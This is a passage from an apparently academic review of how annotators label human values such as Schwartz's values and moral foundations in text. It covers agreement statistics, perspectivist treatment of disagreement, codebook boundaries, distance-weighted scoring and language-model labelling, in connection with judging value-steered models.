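Scharfbillig and colleagues call the agreement among their annotators moderate and note that it is below a commonly cited threshold of 0.667. The Greek team exceeds the threshold with both ten and nineteen values, and the French team exceeds it only with ten. In the earlier task overview, Kiesel and colleagues described the agreement as sufficient.

The threshold comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. An alpha of 0.667 means that annotators disagree a third as often as they would by chance. Other researchers treat 0.60 as "substantial" agreement and 0.80 as "strong". These labels resemble a scale for kappa that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, whose divisions they called arbitrary. No calculation shows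 that a study becomes trustworthy at 0.667. How much agreement a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect and whether the annotators' errors favour one result.

The thresholds also apply to individual annotators, while researchers usually work with merged labels. If three annotators have an alpha of 0.49 and independent errors, a standard formula for averaged ratings gives a reliability of about 0.74:

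(3 × 0.49) / (1 + 2 × 0.49) ≈ 0.74

This is only a rough guide to merged yes/no labels, and it is too optimistic if the annotators share misreadings. Scharfbillig and colleagues stress that the alpha for ValuesML describes the annotations before the curators revised them. Measuring the consistency of the final labels would require two curators to settle the same annotations independently.

Hiring experts doesn't raise agreement much. Scharfbillig and colleagues, citing research on Russian social media posts, report that experts' alpha is typically only about 0.10 higher than non-experts'. They still preferred experts because they expected experts' judgements to follow Schwartz's theory more closely. Extra discussion may not raise agreement much either. The project checked agreement after about four months to see where teams needed more training, but alpha stayed fairly stable within each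 team throughout the campaign.

Changing the task can have a larger effect. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "canceling" and moral foundations, reports an alpha of 0.501 when annotators judged stance but only 0.222 when they judged acceptability. An agreement figure for one question therefore doesn't show that the answers to another are reliable, even within a single study.

Annotators usually agree more when the list of values is shorter, because they have fewer ways to differ. But the gain can be small. Merging nineteen values into ten raised the Turkish team's alpha from 0.408 to 0.463, but the Italian team's only from 0.609 to 0.610. A shorter list also gives less information. An annotator who can choose only "security" can't record whether a text is about the safety of a family or of a country.

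Another option is to allow only one label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project on newspaper editorials whose researchers proposed this to reduce inconsistent coding of emotions and judgements. It prevents disagreement about how many labels to assign, but annotators who see the same two values in a sentence may choose different ones.

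Annotators may also find it easier to locate an evaluation than to classify it. Imamovic and colleagues cite a study of book reviews in which two annotators had an average F-score of 0.698 for finding evaluative expressions, but only 0.519 to 0.586 for classifying the type of attitude. Researchers who report agreement on only one of these steps can therefore mislead readers about the whole task.

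Agreement also depends on which texts are annotated. The ValuesML team leaders picked value-laden articles because earlier research suggested that only about a third of texts express values. The creators of the Twitter corpus used word similarity to find tweets likely to express each virtue and vice. Selecting texts this way makes rare values more common in the sample, which raises kappa even if the annotators judge no better.

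Removing unclear cases after annotation raises agreement even more directly. In *Annotating Cognates and Etymological Origin in Turkic Languages* (2015), two annotators classified the origins of 400 words with a kappa of 0.59. Among the words that neither had marked as inconclusive or as a special case, kappa was 0.92. The higher figure helps show where the difficulty lies, but it applies only to the easier words, and a judge of a value-steered model has to label the unclear replies as well.

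## Is disagreement error, or do readers see different values?

One argument in Touché23-ValueEval supports a multi-party political system because it would bring in many fresh ideas. One annotator linked this argument to universalism, another to achievement and personal security. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the first may have thought more parties could give everyone an equal opportunity, and the second that more parties could solve problems more effectively and so make citizens safer.

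Disagreement may mean that at least one annotator made a mistake, perhaps because the argument was hard or the training was short. If so, longer training, clearer definitions and curation should increase agreement. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a thorough attempt at this, in which researchers trained 27 undergraduates for two months and then kept five, partly because of their agreement with the others. But the researchers also told annotators not to fall back on stereotypes that would raise agreement at the expense of their own beliefs.

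There is some evidence that annotators miss moral content. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an independent expert checked posts in which AI models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases. But checking only these posts could not show what the models had missed, and the expert's judgment is still one person's reading. The annotators had also been told not to speculate without grounds about what a writer meant, so some may have noticed a weak signal and deliberately left it out.

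The other explanation is that both annotators read the argument competently and saw different values in it. Researchers who take this possibility seriously call their approach perspectivism. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as treating disagreement as a source of information instead of a problem to minimise.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) compares weak and strong forms of perspectivism. Weak perspectivists may trust some annotators more than others but still produce a single label, much as MACE does. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels, or predict a separate answer for each group of readers. Sirotkina recommends the weak form for factual questions and the strong form for evaluative ones. Using the weak form for an evaluative question favours whichever group supplied the most annotators, and using the strong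 form for a factual one can make noise look like a real difference in perspective.

Annotators who code values are answering a question about the text, but they often have to supply an unstated premise to do so. Their task is closer to identifying a commenter's stance than to judging whether the comment is acceptable. Annotators in *That is Unacceptable* agreed much less on acceptability than on stance, so evidence that people differ over what is offensive may not apply to values.

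### Whose values?

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) argue directly for perspectivism about Schwartz's values. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and used GPT-4o to remove incomprehensible posts and find more examples of rare values. Another 1,079 Americans then rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post.

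Participants rated how strongly a post expressed each of the nineteen values, from 0 to 6. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and looked at the individual values in a group only if they thought the post expressed that group. Answering "no" for one group could set several ratings to zero, so two participants who disagreed only about that group could appear to disagree about several values.

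Before starting, participants practised on four invented posts and had to answer each correctly before moving on. They then took a test on four more posts, which covered only two values, self-directed action and face. Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to leave. If each answer was effectively yes or no, someone guessing would have passed about 69% of the time. The test probably removed people who were badly confused, but passing it doesn't show that the others understood all nineteen definitions.

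To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues ranked the nineteen values in each post by their ratings and calculated the rank correlation between two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| One person's ratings compared with | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
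| The average rating of everyone else who saw the post | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure is very conservative and shouldn't be read as an absolute level of agreement. Most ratings are zero, so a small change in one rating can move a value past many others in rank. Suppose two people each rate one value 1 and the rest 0, but choose different values to rate 1. They agree on seventeen of the nineteen ratings, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give only zeros, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the analysis.

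The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of the 600 posts that raters agreed on most, from a set of 1,000 posts with more than six raters each. The model's predictions matched an individual's ratings about as well as the average of eight or more other people's ratings did.

The personalised model also uses a person's answers to 25 calibration questions. To choose them, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all nineteen values, giving 570 pairs of a post and a value. They subtracted each pair's average from its ratings, leaving only the differences between people, and used principal component analysis to find patterns in those differences. The 25 largest patterns accounted for 86% of the variation, although 51 people can produce at most 50 such patterns. For each of the 25, the researchers turned the most extreme pair into a question. One asks how far a post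 about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects hedonism.

For each value, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined these answers with the fine-tuned model's output. The gain from personalisation was larger for men and for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues emphasise that people agree with the personalised model more than with one another. But this could happen even if everyone read the posts in the same way and differed only through random slips. A prediction of the shared reading would contain none of those slips, so it would match each person better than another person's ratings do. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.201, a perfect prediction of the shared reading would correlate with one person's ratings at roughly

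√0.201 ≈ 0.45

The personalised model, at 0.334, is still below that.

The rise from 0.294 to 0.334, when the model gained information about the person, is stronger evidence for individual differences. But the forests learned from 3,000 posts, so they could have raised the score partly by correcting errors that the fine-tuned model made for everyone. They changed the predictions for humility the most, although none of the calibration questions is about humility. A version of the forests without the calibration answers would show how much of the gain comes from information about the person, but the comparisons don't include one.

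The study also identifies which values are most subjective, by measuring how far each person's rating was from the average of the others. The distance was about 1.6 points for humility and caring but only 0.4 for personal security. Much of this difference is probably due to how often people saw these values at all, since ratings can't differ much overall when nearly everyone answers zero. Among posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for the value in question, the average rating was 1.35 for humility, 1.24 for caring and 0.21 for personal security.

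### Do people see their own values in a text?

For eight of the nineteen values, participants who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. About one result in nineteen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all eight. Some participants may give high scores on any scale, which could explain part of the pattern. But that habit should affect all nineteen values, and none of the eight is a form of benevolence or universalism.

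Republicans were more likely to see hedonism, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, humility and nature in a post. Age made a detectable difference only for interpersonal conformity.

*That is Unacceptable* sorted its annotators into groups of 41 and 16 by their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. The smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups' ratings averaged 2.03 on a scale of unacceptability from 1 to 4. But the smaller group rated comments on Ellen DeGeneres as more unacceptable (2.27 against 2.05) and comments on the singer Lizzo as less unacceptable (2.59 against 2.72). These differences are small, and annotators did not all rate the same comments, but if the differences are real, an overall average would hide them.

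Projection is compatible with both explanations of disagreement. Someone who prizes achievement may imagine appeals to it, or may be better at noticing appeals that others overlook. Researchers could test this with pairs of texts that are identical except that one includes an appeal to achievement. People who imagine the appeal would report it equally often in both versions, while people who are better at noticing it would report it more often than other readers only in the version that contains it.

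How much projection matters also depends on what the labels are for. If a social media platform wants to show people posts they will experience as caring, it needs to know how each person reads them. A researcher comparing the values in two parties' manifestos needs the same standard for both, and would want to remove the effect of the annotators' own values.

### Predicting which arguments people will dispute

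Careless slips should be hard to predict from a text, so testing whether a model can predict where annotators will disagree helps show whether the disagreement is error. Homayounirad and colleagues tried this with the original crowdworkers' labels from Touché23-ValueEval. They used the eight most common value categories and the four annotators, out of 39, who had labeled the most arguments in common. They counted an argument as "subjective" for a value if the four annotators did not all agree.

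The researchers compared two methods of predicting which arguments annotators would dispute. In the first, models predicted each annotator's labels, and the researchers checked whether the predictions differed. The best version had an F1 of 0.36, against 0.51 for random guessing, probably because a wrong prediction about any one of the four annotators can create a false dispute or hide a real one. In the second, a model learned directly from examples of which arguments annotators had disputed. BERT reached an F1 of 0.70, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 0.80.

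The difference between the methods may be smaller than it looks. For the direct method, the researchers paraphrased arguments until disputed and undisputed examples were about equally common, but they could not do this for the other method. The random-guessing baseline had a precision of 0.53, which suggests that its test data were also balanced. A high F1 is easier to reach on balanced data. The number of arguments they used is also unclear, since the main text gives 9,324 and the appendix 5,270.

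Even so, the direct method's results suggest that disagreement depends partly on the argument, not just on carelessness. They don't show that readers have different perspectives, because vague wording and overlapping categories also cause predictable disagreement. For example, *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* describes a text that is clearly about authority but might also be about loyalty. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of subjectivity mixes differences in interpretation with noise.

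They also propose that achievement is more subjective than universalism because it is tied to personal goals. Their agreement figures don't support this well. Chance-corrected agreement was only "fair" for both achievement and universalism: concern, which was the least common of the eight categories. Agreement was highest for benevolence: dependability, which was among the most disputed values in the study of X posts.

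Ren and colleagues were more successful at predicting individual annotators' labels, using the tweets labeled for moral foundations. An ordinary BERT model scored a macro-F1 of 62.6 out of 100. The score rose to 66.8 when the model learned how much each annotator leaned towards each label, and to 72.8 when it could also process the text differently for each annotator. A simple count of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well as the learned leanings. About four points of the ten-point gain may therefore come from habits, such as applying many labels or very few. The other six look more like differences in reading. But some groups of annotators never saw the same tweets, so the model may also have used an annotator's identity as a clue to the topic.

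### Telling confusion from a different reading

Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed "universalism: concern" and did not express tradition. They were divided about humility, because some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people's disabilities. Epstein and colleagues consider both readings valid. But Schwartz defines humility as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. Raters who counted caution about one's own judgements may have been using a broader, everyday meaning of the word, and a clearer codebook could resolve that disagreement.

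Another post was about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One participant thought it was important to thank people who inspire us, a view that Epstein and colleagues connect with caring and dependability. A second participant thought the post was about the player's success. The two noticed different parts of the same story, and neither seems confused about a definition. Each might well have accepted the other's label if someone had pointed it out.

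A single set of labels can't separate these cases, but follow-up questions could. The table gives the most likely response in each case.

| Why the annotator differed | Asked again later | Given a clearer definition | Shown another reader's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | Changes the label | Changes it only by rereading | Corrects the slip |
| Misunderstood the value | Repeats the label | Changes the label | May notice the misunderstanding |
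| Noticed another part of the text | Usually repeats the label | Repeats the label | Accepts both labels |
| Interprets the text differently | Repeats the label | Repeats the label | Keeps only their own label |

Epstein and colleagues report no repeat ratings, so their central figure is hard to interpret. If people's second ratings of a post correlated with their first at only about 0.25, most of the disagreement between people would be inconsistency. If they correlated at 0.8 on the same measure, people would have stable views that differ, though some of those views might still come from misunderstood definitions.

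*VariErr NLI* (2024) applies such follow-up questions to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label. Two months later, they judged all the explanations without knowing who had written them. The paper treats a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accept their own explanation. This works well for catching slips but is less useful for catching confusion, because someone who misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again two months later.

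Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to separate four sources of disagreement: the difficulty of an item, an annotator's general tendencies, momentary slips, and stable differences in how annotators interpret particular items. Some annotators were consistently stricter than others, and certain pairs accepted each other's explanations unusually often. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had individual standards instead of one shared truth. But there were only four annotators, and acceptance varied nearly as much between items as between annotators. The paper also cautions that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

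The share of disagreement that is error probably varies a lot between tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences about AI responses, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. The share could be higher for value labels, because annotators are supposed to follow a codebook when assigning them, whereas people can reasonably prefer different responses.

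### What a majority vote loses

Suppose 80% of readers would label the sentence about traditional honey as universalism: nature and 20% would label it as tradition. If five randomly chosen annotators vote, tradition wins only about 6% of the time.

If the tradition labels are mistakes, the vote reduces the error rate from 20% to 6%. If they reflect a different reading, the same vote would label only 6% of such sentences as tradition, even though one reader in five sees it in them. The votes are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to know why people disagreed before deciding whether the vote improved the data.

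Voting is worse still when most annotators share a misunderstanding. If 60% of them misunderstand humility in the same way, a majority vote among five gives the wrong label 68% of the time, and adding annotators makes a wrong label more likely. A curator who knows the codebook can correct the label, but a curator who also replaces legitimate readings loses the same information that a vote does.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated groups of annotators who genuinely read texts differently. They assigned 80% of 150 annotators to a majority and 20% to a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting and MACE remained accurate for the majority but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. MACE's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.58, compared with 0.81 for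 NUTMEG, which estimates a separate label for each group.

Unlike keeping every label, NUTMEG can still discard careless answers. But it requires each annotator's group as an input, and the groups were built into the simulation. For real annotators, the obvious groups may not reflect differences in their values. In *That is Unacceptable*, neither age nor gender had a statistically significant relationship with annotators' moral profiles, so dividing them by either would not have separated the people who cared most about loyalty, authority and purity from the rest.

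## Which values should be on the list, and where does one end and the next begin?

Annotators can only assign values in their codebook, so whoever writes it decides what counts as a separate value before anyone reads a text. Kiesel and colleagues invited crowdworkers to name values missing from the 2022 list and received 48 suggestions, including being humane, being fair and being modern. They decided that the existing values, alone or in combination, already covered most of these. A team that treated fairness as a separate value would have labeled the same arguments differently.

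### How long should the list be?

Kiesel and colleagues arranged their values in levels so that researchers can choose how much detail they want. The 54 values are at the bottom, followed by the 20 categories, the four higher-order groups of the Schwartz circle, and two pairs of labels at the top. One pair distinguishes between a personal and a social focus, and the other between values that protect people from anxiety and values that help them grow.

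The table gives results for the 503 American test arguments. "Always yes" is the rule that assigns every label to every argument.

| Level | Labels available | Average labels per argument | F1, always yes | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 54 | about 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Categories | 20 | 3.6 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Higher-order groups | 4 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Personal / social focus | 2 | 1.7 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
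| Self-protection / growth | 2 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Most arguments have both labels in each of the two pairs, even though the labels look mutually exclusive. If arguments have an average of 1.7 of the two focus labels, at least 70% must have both. BERT's F1 of 0.92 for focus is therefore no better than the score from assigning both labels to every argument.

The taxonomy's higher-level labels combine the labels of the separate values, so they can miss how one value changes the meaning of another. One argument, for example, says that South Africa's lockdown hit the most vulnerable people hardest. It is labeled with both a personal focus, because it appeals to a comfortable life, and a social focus, because it appeals to equality. But the speaker is worried about other people's comfort. Kiesel and colleagues, following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, suggest that equality gives the comfortable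 life a social focus here.

Each merger also removes distinctions between values. With 20 categories, good health, a sense of belonging and freedom from debt all become "security: personal". BERT recognised good health unusually well, with an F1 of 0.81, but a user who sees only the category can't tell whether an argument was about health or debt. With ten values, protecting nature and tolerating people who are different both become universalism. With four groups, an appeal to religious faith gets the same label as an appeal to national defence.

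Some values on the longest list hardly ever occur. No test argument appealed to being neat and tidy, so the researchers had to leave that value out of the evaluation. For the 2023 shared task, Kiesel and colleagues chose the 20 categories because social scientists usually analyse values at that level. The team recommends the 54 values for annotation because they are closer to the items in a questionnaire.

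Annotating directly with the broader categories may even be harder. Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023) report in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* that two of them coded 100 arguments with the 20 categories and reached an alpha of only 0.31, whereas the crowdworkers had reached 0.49 on the 54 values. This doesn't settle the matter, because there were only two coders and they worked on a different sample from the crowdworkers. Still, "have good health" is easier to recognise than "security: personal", because a coder has to remember that the latter includes belonging and debt.

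Researchers have also tried using the broad groups to help find the narrow values. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) considers this for the nineteen values, because the hierarchy might help when labels are sparse or ambiguous. According to its subtitle, "hard gating hurts". In hard gating, a system first decides which groups are present and then rules out every value in the others, so it can't detect those values later, however obvious they are. A system that gated its predictions with the 2022 BERT model, which had an average recall of 0.78 for the four groups, would lose about a fifth of the group labels before it looked for any individual values.

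### The trouble with objectivity

Kiesel and colleagues took nine of their 54 values from surveys other than Schwartz's. Some of these are common. A comfortable life, for example, is behind 20% of the American arguments and 26% of the Chinese ones. Seven of the nine fit into Schwartz's categories. For the other two, being logical and having an objective view, they created a new category, "universalism: objectivity", and placed it between tolerance and self-directed thought.

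Schwartz and his colleagues left out a category for truth-seeking because they found that it correlated with values on all sides of their circle. If people who care about truth are about as likely to prize values on one side as on another, truth-seeking has no natural place on the circle.

In the 2023 task, a baseline that always predicted yes had an F1 of 0.46 for objectivity. BERT scored 0.33, and many submitted systems also scored below the always-yes baseline. The best system overall scored 0.52, a small improvement on that baseline, which doesn't use the argument's text. For universalism: nature, the same system scored 0.82 and the always-yes baseline scored 0.17.

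Always yes does well partly because objectivity is common. If a share *p* of arguments has a label, the rule has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

and an F1 of 0.46 means that about 30% of the test arguments have the label. But universalism: concern is even more common, and BERT beat always yes there by 0.67 to 0.54. BERT also lost to always yes on stimulation, humility and benevolence: dependability, though by at most 0.05.

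Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the poor results may be related to Schwartz's reason for omitting the category. That may be so, but a correlation between people's values doesn't by itself make a value hard to find in text. The annotation question seems at least as likely a cause. Annotators had to decide whether a speaker might justify a premise by saying that it is good to be logical, and this reason could justify almost any premise that gives evidence. One annotator might say yes whenever an argument uses evidence, and another only when it recommends using evidence.

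Models can learn the objectivity category. Fang and colleagues paired each premise with statements defining the values, written in the form "It is important to be…", and trained BERT to judge whether the premise implied the statement. Their four versions scored between 0.45 and 0.53 on objectivity. But they also tuned the decision threshold, which could have raised the scores without the model having learned the concept any better.

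Objectivity is also hard to fit into value-based argumentation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that every audience has to rank truth first, and if so, an appeal to truth can't help explain why two audiences disagree. ValuesML uses only Schwartz's nineteen values, which don't include objectivity, so its annotators had to label a demand for more evidence as another value, such as self-direction: thought, or leave it unlabeled.

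### Who benefits, and why?

The ValuesML guidelines, by Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, separate several pairs of values by who benefits. Security is personal if a sentence is about individuals, their family or their friends, and societal if it is about any larger group. One example is a sentence about a woman who seldom feels safe at night and blames immigration. It counts as personal security because it describes one person's experience. A sentence about the safety of women as a group would count as societal security.

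The same test separates benevolence from universalism. A man who checks that his children are OK shows "benevolence: caring", while a programme to help the poorest shows "universalism: concern". News articles and manifestos are mostly about groups, so Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues expected personal security and caring to be rare in them.

The argument datasets use the same value names but set different boundaries between the values. One argument from the Nahj al-Balagha opposes helping the poor in secret, because people who see others giving will learn to do the same. It is labelled benevolence: caring and universalism: concern. Under the ValuesML rules, only concern would fit, because the poor are not close friends or family. Kiesel and colleagues also put "have a world at peace" under universalism: concern, whereas the ValuesML guidelines put peace for the sake of harmony under universalism: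 tolerance. This difference can affect many arguments, since a world at peace is behind 26% of the African ones. A classifier that had learned one codebook perfectly would therefore still get some labels wrong when scored against the other.

Societal security and universalism: concern can both be about protecting a whole group, so the rule for separating them depends on motive rather than on who benefits. In Touché's version, societal security is about "preventing", "averting" or "ending" threats and preserving stability, while concern comes from "empathy", "helping" or a sense of universal justice. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues label a call to protect women from poverty as societal security and a decision to strengthen communities in need as concern, though the same policy could easily do both.

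Take an invented sentence: "The city will open more night shelters before winter." Its label depends on the reason that follows.

| The sentence continues | Motive | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "so that nobody has to sleep in the cold." | Helping | universalism: concern, attained |
| "before the camps at the station become a danger to the public." | Averting a threat | security: societal, attained |

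If the sentence ends at "winter", it states neither motive. The guidelines let annotators look at the surrounding text when a sentence is ambiguous, but tell them not to read too much into it. If the article never gives a reason, one careful annotator could leave the sentence unlabeled while another infers the motive that seems most natural. The disagreement about the school-bus drivers was also about this boundary between leaving a sentence unlabeled and inferring a motive.

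This matters for testing steered models because steering could change a model's reasons without changing its advice. A model steered from the value "concern" towards "societal security" might recommend the same shelters as before. Under the ValuesML rules, the change in reasons would still be a change in value expression, but a judge could detect it only if the output included the reasons.

### Are some confusions worse than others?

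When researchers score classifiers or measure agreement, they could count confusion between nearby values on the circle as a smaller error. Macro-F1 ignores distance on the circle, so if the reference label is tradition, a system gets no credit for choosing either conformity, a nearby value, or self-direction, an opposing one.

A simple alternative gives partial credit according to distance:

credit = 1 − *d*/9

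Here *d* is the number of steps between the predicted value and the correct one, going the shorter way around the circle of nineteen values, so it is at most nine. This version assumes each text has one correct value.

| Values confused | Steps apart | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| security: personal and security: societal | 1 | 0.89 |
| tradition and conformity: rules | 1 | 0.89 |
| security: societal and universalism: concern | 7 | 0.22 |
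| tradition and universalism: nature | 7 | 0.22 |
| tradition and self-direction: action | 9 | 0.00 |

The scoring looks reasonable for tradition and conformity, but it gives little credit for some understandable mistakes, because values that are far apart in people's motives can be close together in a particular text. Societal security and concern are seven steps apart, even though the shelter sentence could express either. Tradition and nature are also seven steps apart, but both are defensible under the guidelines for the sentence about traditional honey.

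The score is also lenient where precision may matter. A detector that confuses personal with societal security loses almost no credit, even though the two relate differently to people's views on immigration. A researcher studying immigration would want the detector to lose most of its credit.

Partial credit also raises the score of a system that picks values at random. With nineteen values to choose from, such a system would be right about 5% of the time but would get an average credit of 0.47. Researchers would have to correct for this, as a distance-weighted version of Krippendorff's alpha does. They would also have to justify treating all the steps as equal.

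*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses distance in training instead. One of its methods, GeoLoss, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

λ × (Σ *yᵢ Dᵢⱼ pⱼ*) / (Σ *yᵢ*)

The sum in the numerator covers every pair of values *i* and *j*. *yᵢ* is 1 if value *i* is among the reference labels and 0 otherwise, *Dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the two values, and *pⱼ* is the probability that the model assigns to value *j*. The method averages the penalty over the training texts, and the constant λ sets its strength. The penalty is therefore larger when the model assigns probability to a value far from the correct one than when it assigns the same probability to a nearby value.

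This works well when a text has one value. But a text may appeal to both tradition and self-direction: action. A model that gives both a probability of 1 then gets a penalty proportional to the distance between the two values, while a model that misses one gets only half that penalty. The ordinary loss still rewards the model for finding both, but the penalty discourages this. That could be a drawback for arguments, most of which combine values from different sides of the circle.

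A second method, GeoSmooth, avoids this conflict by giving a correct value's neighbours small positive targets while keeping every correct value at 1. *Beyond Independent Labels* also includes two controls to test whether Schwartz's order matters. The first puts the values round the circle in random order. If this helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the theory. The second replaces distances on the circle with distances based on how often values occur together in the data. If this works equally well, the labels already contain the information the theory was meant to add.

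The two kinds of distance can differ a lot. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared how often pairs of values shared a sentence in ValuesML with how often each value occurred overall. A ratio of 1 means one value's presence doesn't change how likely the other is. Hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbours, have a ratio of 1.42. But the highest ratio, 2.41, is for hedonism and tradition, probably because the articles mention traditional festivals and national celebrations.

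Tradition and conformity are neighbours on the circle, but their ratio is only 0.33, while tradition and self-direction, which are on opposite sides, have a ratio of 0.73. This probably reflects the annotation rules more than Schwartz's theory. Annotators had to look for one dominant value, so they would usually choose between two similar values but might keep two clearly different ones. A system that learned distances between values from these labels would partly learn what the annotators had to leave out.

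### Other lists of values

Rokeach's 1973 survey has 36 values, divided into desirable end states and desirable ways of behaving. Kiesel and colleagues keep this division in their wording by starting end states with "have" and ways of behaving with "be". Rokeach thought people had fewer than hundreds of values in total, which does not settle how many should be on the list.

In 2010, An-Shou Cheng and Kenneth Fleischmann combined twelve lists into a "meta-inventory" of sixteen values. The large overlap between the lists suggests that researchers in different fields were finding many of the same values. Kiesel and colleagues set the meta-inventory aside because it was coarser than Schwartz's theory. Even so, the meta-inventory separates honesty from other values, whereas Kiesel and colleagues' 20 categories include it under "benevolence: caring", together with being loving, being forgiving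 and having a secure family.

Moral foundations are intuitions that people typically feel when they see a moral violation. Scharfbillig and colleagues consider them well suited to studying moralised political language, but chose Schwartz's values because political texts also appeal to goals that aren't especially moral, such as power. The list of foundations is also unsettled, as some theorists want to add liberty as a sixth to cover resistance to coercion.

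Researchers can also use data to shorten the list. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a tool that lets people reorder their X feeds by the values they want to see. They started with 145 values from six sources, including Rokeach, the psychologist Abraham Maslow and studies of social media. They removed those that couldn't apply to a single post, such as diversity of content, or that depended too heavily on personal taste, which left 111. A language model then labeled posts from 100 users' feeds. When two values had a correlation of at least 0.6 across posts, the researchers kept only one. The final list has 78 values.

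The order of merging affects which values remain. If value A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, but A and C do not correlate strongly, then starting with A removes B and keeps C, while starting with B removes both A and C. Two values can also correlate because they appear in the same kinds of posts, even if they mean different things. In a feed full of holiday posts, tradition and hedonism might look like one value. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may merge values that some people consider distinct, and they describe a trade-off between a manageable list and a detailed one. In an experiment, 257 participants could express what they wanted more precisely with the full library than with a single value system.

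### Can one method cover several lists?

Researchers may not have to choose a single framework if the same tool works for several. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected sixteen datasets and questionnaires from four frameworks: moral foundations, Schwartz's ten values, the seven dimensions of a theory of morality as cooperation, and ten moral rules. They developed a prompt on the moral foundations data and then tried it on data from the other frameworks.

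The prompt has a language model judge all the values on a list at once. On Reddit comments, this worked better than asking about each foundation separately, and the F1 for authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43. To find out why, Chen and colleagues went back to separate questions but included which of the other four foundations had been predicted for the comment. This produced a similar improvement. The model apparently judges a value better when given information about the others, so adding or removing one value could change the labels for the rest.

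The prompt transferred fairly well. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.44 on the American arguments from 2022 and beat the original BERT model. Adding definitions made no significant difference for moral foundations, but it gave the best results for four of the seven dimensions of morality as cooperation. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned less about that theory from their training data. Familiar words such as "humility" can pose the opposite problem, because a model may apply the everyday meaning instead of the codebook's.

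Chen and colleagues also ran the prompt on questionnaires in which each item was written to measure one value. The model assigned more than one value to 17 of the 40 items in a Schwartz questionnaire, compared with 4 of 30 for moral foundations and 12 of 42 for morality as cooperation. One Schwartz item, about being curious and trying to understand all sorts of things, was meant to measure self-direction, but the model also labelled it as stimulation, the neighbouring value on the circle. The model may assign labels too freely. But if expert-written items are hard to keep within one value, ordinary sentences will be harder.

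Labels from different frameworks aren't interchangeable, even when one tool is used for all of them. For example, "care" in moral foundations covers strangers, but "benevolence: caring" in ValuesML doesn't.

### Should everyone use Schwartz?

A common list would make results easier to compare, and Schwartz's has several advantages. Scharfbillig and colleagues point out that researchers have tested it in hundreds of samples from over 80 countries, while the evidence that moral foundations hold across cultures is more mixed. Schwartz's circle also makes testable predictions, which an unstructured list does not. If steering a model towards tradition strengthened self-direction as much as conformity, something would be wrong with the steering, the judge or the use of the circle for text. Finally, 41 of Kiesel and colleagues' 54 values correspond to items in the World Values Survey, so researchers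 can compare the values in a region's texts with what people there say they care about.

Schwartz's popularity may be partly self-reinforcing, however. Chen and colleagues believe that researchers use certain frameworks more often partly because labeled data already exist for them. Using the same value names also doesn't guarantee a common standard, as the different treatments of peace and caring show. Datasets also need to share their boundary rules, or at least publish enough detail for others to convert the labels.

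The list also has to include the value being studied. The 20 categories would be little help in testing whether a language model has become more honest, because a rise in benevolence: caring could just mean that the model had become more affectionate. ValuesML's nearest value is benevolence: dependability, which is mainly about being trustworthy to friends and family. "Be honest" from the list of 54 would be a better label for this test than any of Schwartz's nineteen.

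## Does a text that expresses a value show what its author values?

The sentence "Page four of the questionnaire asks about tradition" mentions tradition without giving it as a reason for anything. It also doesn't show whether the writer values tradition or acts on it.

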